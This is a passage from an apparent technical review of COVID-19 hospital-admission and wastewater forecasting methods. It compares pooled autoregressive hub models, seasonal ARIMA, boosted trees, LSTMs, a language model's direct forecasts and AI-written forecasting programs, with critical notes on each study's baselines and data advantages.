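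*COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) compared this framework with ARIMA and three other methods for forecasting the amount of virus in US sewage. The CDC publishes a weekly viral activity level, which measures how far the virus concentration is above its usual baseline. Infected people shed the virus whether or not they take a test, so this measure remained useful as testing declined.

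The study covered 133 weekly forecasts, from March 2022 to September 2024, for the country and four regions. Every model used only the latest ten weeks of data. Seven of the eleven models came from the sub-epidemic framework, including ensembles of its best two or three fits. The others were an automatic ARIMA, a generalized additive model (a smooth curve through time), a straight line and Prophet.

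The table shows the WIS of ARIMA and of the unweighted ensemble of three sub-epidemic models, in units of the viral activity level.

| Area | 1 week: ARIMA | 1 week: ensemble | 2 weeks: ARIMA | 2 weeks: ensemble | 3 weeks: ARIMA | 3 weeks: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Northeast | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| South | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

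ARIMA and the smooth curve were among the best methods one and two weeks ahead in most areas, while the sub-epidemic ensembles were usually best at three and four weeks. This fits the overshoot problem, since continuing a trend causes the largest errors at long horizons. In the South, however, ARIMA also had the lowest errors at three and four weeks. Several of the differences are small, and Alhassan and colleagues note that the leading models' results overlapped from week to week.

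The largest gap is in the Northeast, where ARIMA's WIS rose from 0.58 at two weeks to 1.00 at three. Many older cities there have sewers that also carry rainwater, so a storm can dilute the virus without any change in infections. If a model treats the resulting drop as a trend, its error grows with each week ahead. This noise could explain part of the gap, independently of any epidemic peak.

The ensemble also gave more reliable intervals. At the national level, its 95% intervals contained 91% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead. Both figures were below 95% but were the highest of any model.

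It is harder to tell whether the sub-epidemic models are better at peaks, because Alhassan and colleagues did not score rises, peaks and falls separately. The ensemble's errors grew during surges, partly because the levels were higher. Their equation also uses C for the viral activity level instead of a cumulative total. Taken literally, this means that a wave starting below K would climb to K and level off there, which limits the overshoot, but it would not fall.

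The comparison also somewhat favoured the best-performing models. Its baseline was a straight line through the last ten weeks, and the ensemble's mean absolute error was 40% to 46% lower. The hubs' baseline, which repeats the last value, would probably have been harder to beat. The ARIMA model was fitted to only ten weekly values, too few to include a complete earlier wave, and it used no data on cases or admissions.

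A hospital would also need to convert the forecast viral level into a forecast of admissions. Sewage signals lead admissions by about 2 to 12 days, and Alhassan and colleagues point out that the lead time and the strength of the link have changed from one variant to the next.

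## Pooled autoregressive models and their rivals, 2024 to 2026

Epimodulation and the sub-epidemic models correct the forecast for one place at a time. One of the strongest recent entries in the US hub is a plain autoregressive model that fits a single set of weights to data from all states. Since 2024 it has competed with machine-learning programs, neural networks and forecasting code that a language model wrote.

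### The weekly task

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub now concentrates on hospital admissions. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that teams forecast weekly admissions for the current week and the next three, giving at least 23 quantiles for each week. Their newest count is for the week before, so the furthest forecast is four weeks past the data. The CDC takes the median of the submissions at each quantile. It chose admissions because most hospitals report them, deaths are often too rare to forecast well, and hospitals can prepare for a surge by adding staff or delaying operations. In June 2025 the hub also began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency-department visits due to COVID-19.

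On 16 October 2026, CDC used 13 forecasts from 12 groups to predict about 3,600 admissions nationally for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. Hospitals had so far reported 3,800 admissions for the week ending 10 October, so the interval for two weeks later ranged from about a third below that figure to about half above it.

The count of 3,800 admissions was incomplete. In 31 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week. If the missing hospitals accounted for a tenth of all admissions, the true count was about 4,200, and a model that took 3,800 as final started about 400 too low. The historical data also have a gap, because the government suspended mandatory reporting from the end of April to the start of November 2024.

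Influenza has a fairly regular winter season that forecasters can use, but the COVID-19 season is less regular. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) review the forecasts of the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University and note that many states, including California, Florida and Texas, had hardly any COVID-19 season that winter, partly because of a wave in late summer. They also excluded the first two pandemic winters as too unusual, which left only two seasons to learn from.

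The next winter was smaller still. National admissions peaked at 2.0 per 100,000 people in the week ending 3 January 2026, compared with 4.2 a year earlier and 2.6 in the wave of September 2025. These figures come from CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, which assesses the agency's season-ahead outlook, not the hub's weekly forecasts. In August 2025 the CDC had expected a winter peak similar to or higher than the previous winter's. Its scenario model predicted a peak around 10 January, which was a week late and much too high. Possible reasons, according to the CDC, include immunity from the summer wave, the absence of a variant that strongly evades immunity, and less testing. Any model that expected the peak to match the previous winter's would have forecast about twice as many admissions at the peak as occurred.

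### Six weights for the whole country

UMass-ar6_pooled comes from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where a research group helped to create the original hub. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, list it among the hub's top individual models and quote the short description that its team submitted. The model takes the fourth root of the admissions, fits an autoregressive model with six lags, shares the weights across all locations and estimates a separate error variance for each. With $y_{s,t}$ as the admissions in state s and week t, this amounts to

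$$x_{s,t} = \phi_1 x_{s,t-1} + \dots + \phi_6 x_{s,t-6} + \varepsilon_{s,t}, \qquad x_{s,t} = y_{s,t}^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_{s,t}) = \sigma_s^2$$

where any constant term is left out. The weights $\phi$ have no subscript s, so California and Vermont use the same six numbers. Only $\sigma_s$, the typical size of the error, differs between them.

The fourth root is the square root of the square root, so 16 admissions become 2 and 10,000 become 10. Unlike a logarithm, it is defined at zero. An error of 0.1 on this scale is about 20% of a count of 16 but 4% of a count of 10,000. That suits weekly admissions, because small counts vary more in percentage terms than large ones.

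The model does no differencing, but it can continue a trend. If the first two weights were 1.5 and −0.5 and the other four were zero, the forecast would be the last value plus half of the last change, which is an ARIMA(1,1,0) with $\phi$ = 0.5. In the worked example, admissions rose from 560 to 700. Their fourth roots are 4.865 and 5.144, so the forecast with these weights is 5.283, or 779 admissions. The same weights would give 770 on raw counts and 783 on logarithms. If $\sigma_s$ were 0.15, a 95% interval would run from 620 to 967, further above the forecast than below it. For a state with a forecast of 16 admissions, the same $\sigma_s$ gives an interval from 8 to 28.

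Pooling matters because each state's series is short. If a team trusted only data from after the 2024 reporting gap and had ten weeks of it, a model with six lags would have four usable weeks per state, because each week it fits needs six earlier values. With four weeks to estimate six weights, infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. The 52 states and territories that the hub covers would together supply 208 usable weeks.

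Pooling data across states helps even a model with one lag. The standard error of an estimated weight is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\phi^2)/n}$, where $\phi$ is the true weight and n is the number of pairs of successive weeks. If the true weight is 0.8 and a state has eight weeks of data, n is 7 and the standard error is 0.23, so the estimate could easily land anywhere between 0.6 and 1. In a model of growth rates, a difference that large can change the long-run forecast several times over. Pooling 52 states would reduce the standard error to about 0.03 if the states were independent, but waves tend to reach many of them together, so the real gain is smaller.

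However, waves reach states at different times. When admissions have already started to fall in some states, their data help set the pooled model's weights for states where admissions are still rising. Models fitted separately to each state could not use that information.

Pooling assumes that every state follows the same pattern. If one state's hospitals report late, or its waves rise faster than elsewhere, the shared weights will be slightly wrong for it every week. The model also shares only weights, so a rise in Florida this week does not affect the forecast for Georgia. Felix and colleagues added a national average to their influenza model, which lets a rise in one state affect the forecasts for others.

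### Carnegie Mellon's seasonal window

The Delphi group's entry, CMU-TimeSeries, ended the 2024–25 season as an autoregressive model with one outside predictor. Shemetov and Weber give its form only roughly, as

$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-7} + \beta_2 x_{t-14} + \gamma_1 y_{t-7} + \gamma_2 y_{t-14}$$

where t is the target date in days, x is the rate of COVID-19 admissions and y is emergency-department visits. The model therefore uses two weeks of admissions and two weeks of visits. Further lags brought little improvement. Of the outside series the group tried, emergency visits improved the scores more than Google symptom searches or wastewater did.

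The group accounted for seasonality by training the model on weeks within four weeks of the same point in the season, so a forecast for mid-January draws on mid-December to mid-February of earlier winters. The model performed much better than an autoregressive model without this window. The approach requires admissions in January to depend on recent weeks as they did in previous Januaries, but the number of admissions can be quite different.

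A climatological model makes the stronger assumption. It forecasts the level itself, using the range of past values around the same week of the year. The group's first submission, on 21 November 2024, was an equally weighted average of two climatological models and a straight line through the last four weeks. For example, if a state had 60 admissions a week that November after about 300 in earlier years, both climatological models might forecast 300 and the line 60. The average would be 220, nearly four times too high. Similar errors occurred in the states that had no season.

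CMU-TimeSeries had a WIS among the top five for influenza that winter but did significantly worse on COVID-19. Shemetov and Weber attribute much of the poor COVID-19 result to that first week. The season's COVID-19 score is also a poor measure of the autoregressive model, because the group submitted a weighted mixture of climatology and the straight line from 27 November. It added the model with emergency visits only on 29 January 2025, more than three weeks after the national peak. From 19 February it used that model alone, except in states without data on emergency visits. The influenza scores are more informative because the group also scored its component models separately. For influenza, the autoregressive model with emergency visits had a very low WIS, but the mixture of climatology and a straight line also did surprisingly well.

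These models lose a lot of accuracy because admission counts are later revised. Shemetov and Weber describe some of the revisions to COVID-19 admissions as massive, with the District of Columbia, Arizona, Minnesota, Missouri and Hawaii among the worst. When they reran their model with the corrected counts instead of those available on each forecast date, it generally beat every other model, including those of other teams, by a good margin. Forecasters didn't have the corrected counts at the time, so this result is an upper limit on the accuracy to be gained from better estimates of the latest week. It also suggests one reason why data on emergency department visits improve the forecasts. Many emergency departments report automatically, and CDC describes the resulting data as reasonably stable, so they may partly make up for recent admission counts that are still incomplete.

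Shemetov and Weber also found that nearly all the forecasters, including those of other teams, kept predicting a decline. During the pandemic, the usual complaint was that forecasts kept rising past the peak. They attributed the new pattern to bias in the data, which would come from both incomplete recent counts and the shape of the waves. If a typical wave rises for five weeks and falls for ten, two-thirds of the training weeks show declines, and a model that cannot distinguish the phases will tend to predict declines. The group has considered fitting a separate model to each phase, though an earlier attempt worked less well than it had hoped.

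### Forecasting programs written by AI

In May 2026 Aygün and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), an AI system that writes scientific software. A language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs it and scores it by its WIS on six recent weeks. The system then picks one of the programs written so far, favouring those with good scores and those it has revised least, and the language model rewrites it. For COVID-19 admissions, each search tested 2,000 programs. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did only modestly better.

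ERA repeated the search through the 2024–25 season, each time choosing a program based on the preceding six weeks and using it to forecast the next period. Across 52 states and territories and four horizons, its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble (lower is better). ERA's forecasts were also better in most states.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the ensemble because Aygün and colleagues used admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season. ERA's programs therefore started each forecast from corrected counts, while the hub's teams had worked with counts as first reported. In the Carnegie Mellon test, an ordinary autoregressive model with corrected data beat all its competitors, so this difference alone could account for a lead of 10%. Running ERA's programs in the hub during a live season would settle whether it does.

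In a second experiment, Aygün and colleagues tested which forecasting ideas work best. They gave ERA the brief public descriptions of eight hub models and had it write its own version of each. Six of the eight scored better than the originals, again with the advantage of corrected data. The two that did worse copied models that had used outside data ERA did not have. The team then had a language model compare pairs of these methods and told ERA to combine the best parts of each pair. Of the 26 hybrids, 11 beat both parent methods. Two AI research tools, Gemini Deep Research and AI co-scientist, supplied further strategies.

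Fourteen of these strategies beat the hub's ensemble: ten hybrids, two ideas from Deep Research, one from AI co-scientist and one of the rewritten hub models. The score pools 624 forecasts, but they come from only three weekly forecast dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025, about three months after the winter peak. With dozens of candidates tested over such a short, quiet period, some would have beaten the ensemble by luck.

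The parent models that appeared most often among the successful hybrids were UMass-ar6_pooled and CMU-climate_baseline, which forecasts from historical averages. Aygün and colleagues conclude that the best strategies start from past averages and recent trends and use other methods to improve on them. One successful hybrid joined UMass-ar6_pooled to CEPH-Rtrend_covid, a model that estimates the reproduction number and projects infections from it. In another, historical averages supplied the seasonal level, and a model built from decision trees learned the short-term departures from it. The finding fits what is known about simple models, but averages and recent trends should also do best in a calm April, so the same result in December would be more convincing.

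### A language model against an autoregression

Language models can also forecast directly. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the last eight weekly numbers of COVID-19 patients in each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked for the next one. They used data from the pandemic and ran everything three times. They also tested a hybrid in which GPT-5 predicts three related series (intensive-care beds, patients on ventilators and Google searches for loss of smell or taste) and an autoregressive model uses those predictions to forecast the number of patients.

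The table gives the MAPE one week ahead, with the counties in three groups of 20 by their average number of patients.

| Method | Fewest patients | Middle group | Most patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 23.8% | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 26.5% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| AR(1) | 32.4% | 26.9% | 20.1% |
| ARX (AR(1) plus three outside series) | 35.7% | 31.2% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5 alone | 25.4% | 22.6% | 19.6% |
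| Hybrid of GPT-5 and ARX | 31.2% | 24.9% | 18.8% |

GPT-5 beat AR(1) in all three groups and was about as good as repeating the last value. The autoregressive models were weak baselines, though. Makkuni and Joshi fitted each one to a single county's last eight weeks, which leaves seven pairs of successive values. With so few pairs, a weight of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.23. An AR(1) without differencing also cannot forecast a continuing rise. An ARIMA with one difference, or one set of weights for all 60 counties, would have been a fairer test.

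The ARX was in a worse position because it has five weights, and seven pairs leave almost no data to check them. Makkuni and Joshi write that eight weeks are enough to avoid overfitting, but in Westmoreland County the ARX had an average error of 84%, with a standard deviation of 583 percentage points. Excluding that county lowers its average error in the busiest group from 26% to 23%. The hybrid beat the ARX in every group. That could mean that GPT-5 smooths out noisy predictors, as Makkuni and Joshi suggest, or only that the ARX had a lot of room for improvement.

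Pennsylvania published a 14-day average of patients in hospital, so successive weekly values shared seven days of data, which favoured forecasts that change little. Nearly every method lagged, with its predicted changes matching the real changes best when shifted by a week, as they would for a forecast that repeats the last value. Only the hybrid in Berks County and the ARX in Philadelphia matched the timing. GPT-5 was also given the county's name and the dates, and its training text probably included accounts of the same waves, but its forecasts were still a week late.

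### Boosted trees in South Carolina

*Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (Saha, Woo and Rennert, October 2026) is the latest study to include a comparison with a seasonal ARIMA. It forecast weekly hospital admissions in South Carolina for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus), both separately and combined. The researchers trained the models on data from September 2020 to October 2025 and tested them on the weeks from 15 November 2025 to 21 February 2026. They compared their main method, XGBoost, with the seasonal ARIMA and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. In an adaptive version of XGBoost, they rescaled the forecasts by the ratio of past admissions to past predictions.

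| Weeks ahead | SARIMA | XGBoost | Random forest | Adaptive XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 34.5 | 21.5 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 37.3 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 36.8 | 27.5 | 36.2 | 19.6 |

These are mean absolute errors in weekly COVID-19 admissions. Plain XGBoost's error was 25% to 38% lower than SARIMA's at every horizon, but XGBoost also had more data. SARIMA used only past COVID-19 admissions, while the tree methods also used diagnoses, emergency visits and positive tests from two large health systems in the state. Each COVID-19 tree model used more than 200 variables derived from such series. An ARIMAX with emergency visits would have shown how much of the gain came from the trees and how much from the data.

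The test season was also poorly suited to SARIMA, whose yearly pattern came from five winters with larger national waves. The national peak that winter was less than half the previous year's. Saha and colleagues did not include a last-value baseline, so we can't tell whether SARIMA was less accurate than repeating the latest observation.

For the three diseases combined, SARIMA had the lowest error of the four methods at four weeks ahead, with 141 admissions against 156 for adaptive XGBoost and 291 for plain XGBoost. Influenza made up most of the national total at the winter peak, and its season is more regular. At two weeks ahead, though, SARIMA had the highest error.

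Saha and colleagues then issued forecasts from late February to mid-June 2026, before the outcomes were known. A model trained on the combined total had a lower error than the sum of three separate forecasts at every horizon. At four weeks, its error was 22 admissions, compared with 43 for the sum. They published no SARIMA results for this period, so this stricter part of the study does not test the autoregressive approach.

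### Neural networks and the Omicron peak

UMass-ar6_pooled shares weights between states, but its forecast for one state doesn't use recent data from the others. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that both shares weights and uses data from other states. Its inputs for each state are recent cases, recent admissions and an average of admission rates in other states, weighted by the number of Facebook friendships linking them to that state. For example, if a state had three times as many links to a state with a rate of 4 as to one with a rate of 8, the average of the two would be 5. The final forecast for each day ahead is the median of the forecasts from 15 networks.

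Wang and colleagues compared it with the hub's forecasts of daily admissions in two waves. The table gives the average WIS over 28 days.

| Forecast | Delta (June–September 2021) | Omicron (December 2021–February 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial LSTM | 29.3 | 45.2 |
| Hub ensemble (median) | 33.0 | 71.3 |
| Hub baseline | 38.0 | 89.1 |
| Hub ensemble weighted by past scores | 48.1 | 90.9 |

The network's WIS was 11% lower than the median ensemble's in the Delta wave and 37% lower in the Omicron wave. Most of the Omicron gain came from the peak. The ensemble's penalty for forecasting too high was 28.8 and the network's was 10.3, while their penalties for forecasting too low were almost equal. On 3 January 2022 the network forecast that admissions would soon start to fall, while the ensemble overshot. The ensemble was better on 13 and 20 December, during the rise. The network's 95% intervals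 contained 90% of outcomes, and the ensemble's contained 69%.

The Facebook links explain only part of this. Without them, the network's mean absolute error in the Omicron wave rose from 66 to 79 admissions, still well below the ensemble's 108. Adding case counts from connected states as well raised the error to 127. Omicron had increased the number of cases per admission from 13 to 29, so the relationship between cases and admissions that the network had learned from earlier waves no longer held.

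These results need some discounting because Wang and colleagues ran the test retrospectively and scored every forecast against a seven-day average of admissions. The hub's teams had forecast raw daily counts, which dip at weekends. The hub's median ensemble is a strong benchmark, unlike the AR(1) in Pennsylvania, but the study did not include an autoregressive model, so it does not show whether the network beats a pooled one trained on the same smoothed data.

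### Simulated outbreaks

*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* ranked 14 models by weighted interval score on every forecast across 324 simulated epidemics, then averaged each model's ranks on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). At seven days, ARIMA scored 0.31, second to a vector autoregression (VAR) that forecasts patients in hospital, infections and people's movement together. At 14 days, ARIMA scored 0.36 and came third, behind the VAR and a transmission model.

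ARIMA's mean absolute percentage error was much worse than those ranks suggest. At 14 days it was 135%, compared with 100% for the baseline and 39% for a simple exponential curve. A method can rank well on most forecasts and still have a high average error if a few of them are badly wrong.

The ARIMA was at a disadvantage here too, because the researchers chose its orders, (3,0,3), by searching on a single simulated epidemic and then used them for all 324. Those orders include no differencing, a choice that suits few epidemics. The baseline was also weak because it forecast the average of the past seven days, which lags about three days behind the latest count when counts are rising or falling. The VAR received daily infections and movement data without delay or error, and its scores worsened when the researchers delayed those series or added noise to the infections.

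Autoregressive models did best while the epidemic was growing fast. The VAR's average rank (lower is better) was 0.11 when each infected person infected at least three others, and 0.44 when transmission was low. A forecaster could in principle switch methods as the reproduction number changes, and an ensemble that did so performed best on the simulated data.

The researchers then ran the models on real numbers of COVID-19 patients in Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States in 2020. ARIMA beat the baseline at seven days, with an error of 22% against 26%, but did worse at 14 days, with 48% against 38%. Exponential smoothing had shown the same reversal in Germany and Poland that autumn. Only one of the 14 models, a transmission model, beat the seven-day average at 14 days. The median of all 14 had an error of 27%, lower than that of any single model.
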